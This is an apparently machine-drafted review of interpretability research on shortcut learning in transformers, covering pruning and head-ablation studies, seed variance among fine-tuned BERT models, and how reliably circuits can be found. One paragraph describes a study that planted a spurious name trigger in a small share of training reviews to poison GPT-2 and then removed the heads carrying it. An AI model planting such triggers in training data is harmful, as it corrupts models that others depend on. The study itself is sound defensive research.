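The main network had six layers of eight attention heads. Ahuja and colleagues froze its weights and gave each of the 48 heads a gate. They then used a mask search with a sparsity penalty to select which gates to close, and closing a gate set that head's output to zero. Merrill and colleagues had pruned neurons to find competing subnetworks in the parity task. Ahuja and colleagues also varied the data used for pruning, to test whether it could determine which rule the pruned network followed.

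They ran the search in three ways on a copy of the network saved at step 15,000 of 300,000, when it scored 30% on the out-of-distribution test.

| Examples used in the search | What the search rewards | Out-of-distribution accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Right answers | 23% |
| 100 examples like those in the test | Right answers | 100% |
| Training data and 100 examples like those in the test | Right answers on the training data, wrong answers on the 100 | 0% |

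Pruning on the training data removed about 80% of the attention heads and kept in-distribution accuracy, but the network moved slightly closer to the shortcut. So making a network smaller doesn't by itself remove a shortcut. With 100 disambiguating examples, the search found heads that answered every test question correctly.

To isolate the shortcut, the researchers minimized

$$\text{error on training data} - \text{error on the 100 examples} + \lambda \times \text{expected number of open gates}.$$

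The minus sign rewards mistakes on the 100 examples. The resulting subnetwork still scored 100% in distribution, so its behaviour matched the linear rule on both kinds of sentence.

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the searches on copies of the network saved every 1,000 training steps. A linear-rule subnetwork appeared at around step 6,000. By about step 9,000 they also found a subnetwork that scored 100% out of distribution, although the full network scored only about 5%. So for a while the network almost always used the shortcut, even though some of its heads were enough to follow the intended rule.

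Both subnetworks persisted for most of the rest of training, even after the full network had largely switched to the hierarchical rule. In modular addition, by contrast, the memorized components shrank once the network relied on the rule. Good out-of-distribution performance is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost its shortcut.

The researchers found the same pattern in the verb-agreement task and in a task that changes past-tense sentences to the present, and it also held in networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer. With one head per layer, the searches found neither subnetwork on average across five seeds. Yet the full one-head networks averaged about 70% on the test, compared with 60% for those with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this. The mask may have been too coarse, because a network with six heads in total has only 64 possible masks, and no mask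 can separate two rules that use the same head.

### Did the search find the rule or build it?

These results matter for shortcut removal only if the network already used the hierarchical subnetwork before the search. The search might instead have created it, a possibility Cao and colleagues tested for with random weights.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives a simple argument for taking this possibility seriously. Suppose each subnetwork of an untrained network has a tiny probability $q$ of performing well. If there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none performs well is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and $S$ grows. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proved that pruning a large enough random network can be as powerful as training its weights.

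Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. For any transformer with $L$ layers and weights that are not too large, a random transformer with $4L$ layers and enough width will, with high probability, contain a close approximation of it. Setting individual weights to zero is enough to expose that approximation. When a mask can remove any individual weight, the existence of a subnetwork that follows a rule is therefore not evidence of what the original network learned.

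Ahuja and colleagues' masks were much less flexible because they could only keep or remove whole heads. That allows $2^{48}$ masks, compared with $2^{18{,}000{,}000}$ for a mask over all 18 million weights. A 48-bit mask also can't store arbitrary answers to 100 questions with four options each, which would take 200 bits. When the researchers ran all three searches on randomly initialized networks, a control that Lepori and colleagues also used, every search failed.

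But a search has much better components to choose from in a trained network than in a random one. Some heads might identify the main clause because that helps with copying, and the search might have made them decisive on questions by switching off the heads that normally outweigh them. The full network would then have contained the components needed for the hierarchical rule without having learned to apply it to questions.

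The best evidence against this comes from changing the training data. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, and the full network generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps. They then tried to extract a linear-rule subnetwork from it, using 128 combinations of search settings. The lowest accuracy they reached was 25%, which is chance, whereas a linear-rule subnetwork would have scored 0%. So even in a trained network, the search over heads could not produce the shortcut when training had given the network no reason to learn it. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, the full network's accuracy fell to 0%, and the search found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule.

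In that reverse experiment, some subnetworks scored higher on the out-of-distribution test, but their in-distribution accuracy was very low. This may be because the extra clause in the test sentences comes before the main verb, which makes the second auxiliary the correct one to move. A subnetwork that always moved the second auxiliary would score perfectly on these sentences without using phrase structure, but would fail on the training sentences, where the correct auxiliary comes first. A search that uses only test-type examples can therefore replace one shortcut with another, and ruling this out requires both scores.

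A similar problem arose in the tense task, where making the main verb agree with the first noun always gives the right answer. Networks trained to predict only the output sentence scored well, but their computations did not look tree-like. A simple classifier identified words' grammatical categories from these networks' internal states only 50% of the time, compared with 99% for networks trained to predict every word. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the networks trained only on the output sentence scored well by using the first-noun rule.

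### A hundred labels or better training data

The search reached 100% with 100 labelled examples, while the retraining experiment used 10,000. This doesn't establish that removal needs a hundredth as many examples, because Ahuja and colleagues did not report fine-tuning (further training) on the same 100, and the retraining experiment does not show that 10,000 were necessary. Fine-tuning might have overfitted to so few sentences, or it might have quickly strengthened a rule the network already had.

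The searches also selected which heads to keep, rather than deleting only the shortcut. The two subnetworks may share heads, so deleting every head in the linear one could also damage the hierarchical one. Bhaskar and colleagues examined this kind of overlap in BERT.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) came closer to comparing pruning against training on better data. Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full networks translated 47% of the test sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka then used part of the test-type data to train a mask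 that selected which individual weights to keep. The resulting subnetworks translated 91% of the remaining test-type sentences correctly, with almost no loss of accuracy on sentences like those in the training data.

They then erased the information about phrases attached to indirect objects from the subnetworks' internal state. If the subnetworks had relied on the right grammatical structure, their accuracy should have fallen to zero. It fell only partway, so the subnetworks were also using some other method, which the networks had learned early in training. Pruning had nearly doubled the score without producing a subnetwork that consistently followed the intended rule. The objection that the search built some of the ability is also stronger here than for Ahuja and colleagues' heads, because the mask covered single weights. On a harder test, where the phrases described the subject, pruning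 raised accuracy from 0% to an average of 57%, with large differences among the three seeds.

Adding relevant training data brought the full network close to the pruned subnetwork's accuracy on the indirect-object test. Kumon and Yanaka added sentences in which a relative clause, rather than a phrase like "in the room", described an indirect object. The full network's accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammatical information, so the extra data also made the network rely more on the intended structure.

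Training data can favour the hierarchical rule for question formation without containing a single disambiguating question. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed only the statements that the network had to copy. All 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of these statements had a clause interrupting the main one, such as "who doesn't sing", but the networks strongly favoured the rule when every statement had one. The copied statements also had to be varied. With fewer than five sentence structures, networks handled the structures they had seen but could not extend the rule to others, and they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule only with 50 or more. Someone who can retrain the network may therefore need suitable ordinary sentences more than labelled counterexamples to the shortcut.

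Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made the outcome less predictable. Some runs settled at 0% or 100% on the out-of-distribution test, while others swung between the rules throughout training, although their in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found similar clusters near 0% and 100% across 80 seeds. An average over five seeds, such as Ahuja and colleagues' 76%, can therefore combine networks that follow different rules, and the hierarchical subnetwork that a mask isolates in one network may not exist in another.

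## Why removing the word-overlap heads from BERT makes it worse

In natural language inference, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, the collection from which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns, has about 393,000 training pairs. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that this gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for only 261. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get those right by looking for the negation, without working out who did what to whom.

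McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to catch networks that use the shortcut. One pair has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". All the words match, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. HANS has 30,000 pairs, built from 30 templates, and the hypothesis follows in half of them. A network that relies on the shortcut scores close to 100% on those pairs and close to 0% on the rest. A network that picked evenly among its three answers would score 67% on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, because "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as correct there. BERT, a language model Google pretrained on a large amount of text, did well on MNLI after fine-tuning but scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object.

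An obvious repair is to find the attention heads that detect shared words and remove them. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on a BERT that they had fine-tuned on MNLI themselves. Separately trained copies of BERT vary widely on HANS, and this one did much better on swaps. The researchers concentrated on the four kinds of pair where it did best:

| Kind of pair | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Accuracy |
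|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The doctor advised the president | The president advised the doctor | 86.7% |
| Preposition | The judge by the actor stopped the banker | The banker stopped the actor | 73.5% |
| If-clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept | 33.0% |
| Reported clause | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted | The tourists shouted | 33.4% |

### Twelve subnetworks from one network

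Before removing particular heads, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for subnetworks that follow different rules, like those in the small grammar transformer. They used structured pruning, which removes whole attention heads or MLPs instead of single weights, partly because Wen and colleagues had proved that a mask over single weights can produce behaviour the original network never had. They froze BERT's weights, used mean ablation, and searched for a mask that kept the predictions on MNLI as close as possible to the full network's. They ran the search with 12 random seeds, first removing 50% of the parts and then 70%. The search could have removed MLPs but never did, so the subnetworks differed only in their heads.

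With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full network on MNLI, but their accuracy on the if-clause pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The one that reached 50.2% was better at if-clauses than the full network, but it scored only 19.5% on swaps. Another scored 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on if-clauses. Someone who pruned BERT to save memory and tested it only on MNLI could not notice these differences.

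At 70%, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI, but almost none generalized to any of the four kinds of pair. They did slightly better than the full network on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, as expected if they follow the shortcut.

### Shared heads instead of competing subnetworks

Merrill and colleagues explained the late jump in test accuracy on the parity task as a competition in which a small subnetwork took over from a large, mostly separate one. If BERT's improvement on HANS came about in the same way, the subnetworks that follow different rules should consist of different parts, and the network's effective size should shrink as it begins to generalize. Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a chosen dataset is within 3 points of the full network's.

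Both predictions failed. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all. If each of 12 searches had kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, we would expect all 12 to share only $144 \times 0.3^{12}$ heads, or about 0.00008. Four of the nine heads mostly link a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Some of the rest attend to the previous or next token, or to the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core.

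To measure effective size, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned copies of the network saved during fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off early and accuracy on HANS rose much later, as in grokking. Effective size measured on MNLI stayed about the same throughout, but effective size measured on HANS rose steeply as the network began to generalize. The nine heads were already in the pruned subnetworks just before that rise. The researchers conclude that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features such as word overlap, and then generalizes by adding heads that use the core's output.

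The rise in effective size is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Early in training, the network answered "entailment" to nearly all of these pairs, and even a tiny subnetwork can do that. More complex behavior would probably need more heads, whether they built on the core or formed a separate subnetwork. The subnetworks could also overlap simply because every search had to reproduce BERT's answers on MNLI. Any head that BERT needs for comparing two sentences would then appear in all of them, whichever rule they followed. Removing the shared heads is a more direct test.

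### What happened when the heads were gone

Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of the nine heads in turn from the full network, then removed three of the early heads together. The table gives the percent accuracy after each removal.

| Removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | If-clause | Reported clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
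| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
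| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Layer 2 head 5, layer 3 head 7 and layer 4 head 0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 lowered accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, but lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing all three early heads lowered accuracy on swaps to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only to 80.4%. Without these heads, BERT followed the shortcut on almost every swap. General damage can't explain this, because a network that guessed would score far above 3.6%.

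This is worse than the result in the earlier example of two rules in series, where ablating the overlap detector left the two answers tied because both rules had lost their input. In BERT, something else still favored "entailment". Other heads may also detect shared words, or the later layers may treat two similar sentences as entailment unless they receive evidence that the word order has changed. The ablations don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they do show that BERT needed the early heads more for resisting the shortcut than for using it.

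Bhaskar and colleagues also say that the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that heads outside the core rely on several core heads at once. The combined loss was greater for swaps (83.1 points, against a sum of 75.8) and slightly greater for prepositions, but it was smaller for if-clauses (12.9 points, against a sum of 21.1).

Removing the later heads had different effects. Removing head 10 of layer 10 raised accuracy on if-clauses from 33.0% to 41.1% and on reported clauses from 33.4% to 38.7%, but lowered it slightly on swaps and prepositions and by 1.8 points on MNLI. Removing head 11 of layer 8 raised accuracy on all four kinds of pair but lowered it by 2.3 points on MNLI.

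### How far the conclusion holds

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating the "heuristic" components cannot make the model more robust. Their table supports this well for the early heads, but the general claim is too strong because removing some of the later heads did help. They report only one combination, the three early heads, so it is unclear how much removing several late heads together would help.

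Still, the gains may mean little. Even at 41.1%, the network got most of the if-clause pairs wrong. Each kind of pair has 1,000 examples, so differences of a point or two could be chance. More importantly, the hypothesis does not follow in any of the four kinds, so an ablation that made BERT less inclined to answer "entailment" would raise all four scores without making it better at telling which hypotheses follow.

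Bhaskar and colleagues' results for GPT-2, a text-generating model of similar size, suggest that this happens. Removing head 5 of layer 5 raised accuracy on if-clauses from 47.4% to 57.6% but lowered it from 88.8% to 85.1% on pairs with "since", where the hypothesis does follow. Of the 12 heads common to all of GPT-2's subnetworks, 10 had opposite effects on these two kinds of pair. Ablation therefore seems to work partly by making the model favor one answer over the other, although for head 5 the gain was larger than the loss.

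RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that does much better on HANS, had 11 shared heads. Removing the most important one lowered accuracy on preposition pairs from 93.2% to 73.9%. Removing another raised accuracy on if-clauses by 4.1 points and lowered it on reported clauses by 10.0. The damage was generally smaller than in BERT, but again no single removal fixed the model's errors without causing new ones.

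A head can also carry a shortcut while contributing little else to the task. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Inserting the misleading name into a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points. They traced the effect mainly to heads in the last two layers, which read the name and add their output directly to the score for one of the answers. Switching off such heads reduced the drop from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point.

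This is close to having two rules run side by side. The heads that Eshuijs and colleagues removed were near the end of the network, where little else could depend on their output, while the removals that harmed BERT most were in layers 2 to 4. Also, an actor's name is useless for judging a review, but matching the words in two sentences is a sensible first step in comparing their meanings. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only one kind of shortcut, and they warn that later heads can compensate for removed ones.

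### Why the grammar network looked different

The small transformer that learned to form questions contained subnetworks for both the shortcut and the intended hierarchical rule, and neither seemed to depend on the other. Part of the difference from BERT comes from how the researchers searched for subnetworks. Ahuja and colleagues used 100 disambiguating examples to find the heads that served the hierarchical rule. Bhaskar and colleagues' search rewarded only agreement with the full network on MNLI, so it did little to select heads that help on HANS. Ahuja and colleagues also never deleted only the shortcut's heads, so the two networks may be more alike than the results suggest.

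The two networks were also trained differently. The grammar network started from random weights and was trained only on examples that fit both rules. BERT had already been pretrained on a large amount of text, and its word-matching heads may have formed then. When Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may or may not mean the same thing, eight heads appeared in all the subnetworks, and five of them were also in the core for MNLI. Head 0 of layer 4 was again the most important. Removing it lowered accuracy on misleading question pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%, but on ordinary pairs only from 91.2% to 90.2%. Unlike the grammar network's training data, MNLI contains some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. BERT could therefore reduce its errors by learning corrections to the shortcut, and those corrections would naturally use the same word-matching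 heads.

### Removing single weights instead of heads

Removing a whole head may remove both a shortcut and a correction to it. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, instead searched for individual weights to remove from a fine-tuned BERT. They first trained a deliberately weak model on 2,000 MNLI examples, assuming it would learn little but shortcuts. Their search then gave less importance to examples that were easy for the weak model. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on all of HANS, where the pure shortcut scores 50%, rose from 62.0% to 68.7%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Retraining BERT with the same weak model reached 67.1% on HANS and 81.0% on MNLI, so removing weights did slightly better on both. Searching for weights to remove without the weak model reached only 64.2% on HANS.

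Meissner and colleagues' search removed more weights from the early layers than from the late ones, and more from the attention heads than from the MLPs. Removing whole heads did the most harm in this same region. Masking single weights may weaken a head's contribution to the shortcut while preserving the parts of its output that other heads use, but nobody has traced the removed weights to check.

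Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, used a similar method, called product of experts. They trained a simple classifier on word-overlap features and combined its probabilities with the main network's during the mask search, minimizing

$$-\log \frac{p_{\text{main}}(y)\, p_{\text{overlap}}(y)}{\sum_{k} p_{\text{main}}(k)\, p_{\text{overlap}}(k)},$$

where $y$ is the right answer and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose there are two answers and the main network gives each a probability of 0.5. If the overlap classifier gives the right answer 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, so the search gains little from such an example. If the overlap classifier gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and the search has a strong reason to keep weights that help the main network get it right.

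In BERT-large, a larger version of BERT, removing half of the weights in this way raised accuracy on HANS from 69.4% to 75.4%. Retraining the full model with the same loss raised it to 76.3% and kept slightly more accuracy on MNLI. Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy on HANS to 60.2%. However, the results of retraining can vary widely between runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a retrained BERT whose accuracy on misleading word-overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to an average of 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three seeds.

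Liu and colleagues got a much stronger result when they added HANS's own training examples to the search. Subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT then reached nearly 100% accuracy on the HANS test set and stayed close to the full network on MNLI. But the same search also reached very high accuracy on HANS in a BERT that nobody had fine-tuned for the task, so the search must have created at least part of the behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned BERT already contained the intended rule. HANS has only 30 templates, and a search over millions of weights may just have learned to recognize them. Anyone who has examples like these can also add them to the training data, which McCoy and colleagues found reduced the failures.

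### Larger models

The three models that Bhaskar and colleagues studied each have about 120 million parameters, and all were classifying pairs of sentences. The researchers warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might learn to generalize differently. Larger models do behave differently on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The models did poorly when given only the question but improved sharply with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the larger ones did better.

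Newer models can still be susceptible to the word-overlap shortcut after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Adding general, plain-language principles for the task to the training raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

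These experiments, from Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplified components of language models with a billion parameters or more, and did not remove any heads. The components help track grammatical links, such as the one between "who" and "liked" in "The man knows who the teacher liked". Amplifying them made the models better at judging whether sentences are grammatical, which is a different task from deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

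## How much depends on the random seed, from one hundred BERT models

Bhaskar and colleagues analyzed a BERT from a single training run, and another run on the same data might have produced a network that performs quite differently on HANS. To measure this variation, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

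All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their accuracy varied much more on the HANS pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 12 points. The table compares the 100 networks with Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT on the four kinds of pair they studied.

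| Kind of pair | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 | Standard deviation | Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 | 86.7% |
| Preposition | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 | 73.5% |
| If-clause | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 | 33.0% |
| Reported clause | 2% | 17% | 42% | 8 | 33.4% |

Bhaskar and colleagues' network scored higher on swaps than any of the 100 BERT models, though its training settings may have differed as well as its seed. Removing one head lowered its score on swaps by 41 points, whereas a typical BERT's score could fall by at most 19.

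Given this spread, an easy alternative to removing heads may be to train several networks and keep the one that does best on a few disambiguating examples. This would help with swaps but not with every kind of pair. On passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", the best of the 100 networks scored 4%.

### Two groups of networks

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked at how those settings are arranged, using the same 100 networks. They took two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and measured the loss of the mixtures

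$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks lie in the same basin, like two points on one valley floor. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

The five networks with the highest accuracy on word-overlap pairs were connected to one another, and so were the five with the lowest, but barriers mostly separated the two groups. The researchers sorted the networks into two basins using only their loss on ordinary MNLI examples, and found that a network's basin helped predict its accuracy on HANS. The basins explained only some of the spread, and networks near the boundary fell in between. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes sorting by basin and sorting by HANS accuracy as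 essentially equivalent.

Networks in the better basin do not follow the intended rule either. They did better on word-overlap pairs but tended to do worse on pairs such as the if-clauses, where the shortcut is to accept any complete clause of the premise as entailed. Moving a network from one basin to the other could therefore replace one shortcut with another, which would look like a success if only word overlap were tested.

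Longer training on the same data doesn't reliably move a network out of the worse basin. Juneja and colleagues followed networks during fine-tuning on QQP's question pairs. Those near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better basin, but those near the middle of the worse one settled further into it. Ablation changes a network much more abruptly than a few extra training steps, so it might move the network past the barrier between basins, but these experiments didn't test that. The split into separate basins may also be peculiar to language, since most work on image classifiers has found that separate runs end up in the same basin.

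### How many runs a claimed gain needs

Suppose unpruned networks average 30% on a test where the shortcut fails, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a researcher claims that pruning raises the average to 40%. (These numbers are invented, but the spread is close to the real one.) If the researcher compares one pruned network with one separately trained unpruned network, the difference has a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2} \approx 17$ points. Two unpruned networks would differ by 10 points or more over half the time, so a 10-point gain in this comparison is almost no evidence that pruning helped.

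With $n$ networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference is $12\sqrt{2/n}$. Five of each give 7.6 points, which is still too much to reliably tell a gain of 10 from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $g$ at the usual 5% significance level, when the standard deviation is $s$, the researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{g}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 12}{10}\right)^2 \approx 23$$

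networks of each kind. A gain of 5 points would take about 90.

Testing the same network before and after pruning is much more efficient, because the differences between networks' starting scores cancel out. The precision then depends on how much the gain varies between networks. If the gain averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, five networks give a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Measuring that variation requires more than one network. Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT gained 8 points on if-clauses when they removed one late head, which is probably a real change in that network. Removing the same head may well have a similar effect in other fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained BERT, but confirming this would require testing several of them.

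Some of the spread between runs comes from luck with the test questions, and the rest from real differences between the networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated the two by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of BERT-base's test error was 0.80 points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences. Luck can't explain much of the spread on HANS. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, it would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points, and the standard deviation for swaps was 17.

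### Seeds in larger models

There is much less evidence for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning a large model is expensive, and it uses three seeds itself. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds and found standard deviations of up to about 4 points on standard language tasks, though the tests were in-distribution. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds to find how large a difference had to be to be meaningful. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling, and the project had been reporting differences too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

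McCoy and colleagues started all their networks from the same pretrained BERT, and guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the spread even larger. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports their guess. It combined seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. Models with the same pretraining loss still generalized differently, so the loss couldn't be used to pick a good one.

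The researchers also could not trace a good result to either a seed's starting weights or its data order. They paired the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each, and trained all 100 combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other starting weights. This is a problem for removal experiments on large models, which usually have only one pretrained copy to work with. Repeating the fine-tuning many times may still miss most of the variation.

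### Whether a search finds the same circuit twice

A search for a circuit involves random choices even when the network is fixed. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 for weights whose removal would suppress a small set of facts, such as that a cafe is a kind of restaurant. Their search rewarded masks that made the model uncertain about those facts, preserved its other predictions and removed as few weights as possible.

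By that standard it worked. Removing 1.4% of the searched weights raised the perplexity on one group of fact sets by 591, from an average of 162. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a higher value means the model gives the right word a lower probability.) Removing the same number of random weights raised it by 24. Perplexity on other facts and on ordinary text hardly changed.

But when they repeated the search with three seeds, only 3–4% of the weights found in any of the three sets were in all three. Three random sets of that size would share about 0.005%, so the overlap is far above chance, but it is too small to support the claim that the facts are stored in one particular set of weights. When the search selected whole neurons instead, the overlap was 34–44%, but removing those neurons also did more damage to other facts.

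Bayazit and colleagues then combined the weight masks for three of the fact sets:

| Weights removed | Rise in perplexity on the target facts | Rise on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 379 | 0.7 |
| Everything in any of the three masks | 1,984 | 45 |
| Only what all three masks share | 8 | 4 |

Removing the shared weights did almost nothing, so they were not an essential core. There seem to be many ways to disrupt the same facts, and each search finds one of them. If shortcuts are similar, other parts of the network might also be able to carry the shortcut, even when an ablation succeeds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation but doesn't establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

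The choice of search method can matter even more than the seed. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate each component's importance from slightly different signals, and the resulting circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLPs that shared, on average, only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

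Much of the overlap between tasks came from general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The researchers also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing those specific to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the removal hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. An experimenter who subtracts the intended rule's circuit from the shortcut's circuit therefore can't assume that the remaining components serve only the shortcut.

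The circuit a search finds also depends on the examples it uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from one input to the next even when computed exactly. When a search averages these scores over a limited dataset and then applies a cut-off, small differences in scores produce different circuits. Better methods can reduce this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced a method whose circuits overlapped across resampled datasets at least as much as the standard method's did. It also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the network itself and no search can remove it.

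### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When several searches find different circuits, researchers usually choose between them by faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this criterion picks the better circuit. They compared circuits of equal size, found by the same method for the same task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely its probabilities matched the full model's. On fresh prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's own answer.

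In four tasks on pretrained language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the fresh prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. These figures are for ablations that replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from another prompt. Across all four search methods, the rate was 18.0% with this kind of ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

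Geng and colleagues blame the ablation itself, because it changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can score well because it works with the replaced signals, even if it doesn't do what the full network does. For 100 pairs that the score had consistently misranked, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, making it easier to flip a close ranking by chance, but a correction counted only if it also held on fresh prompts.

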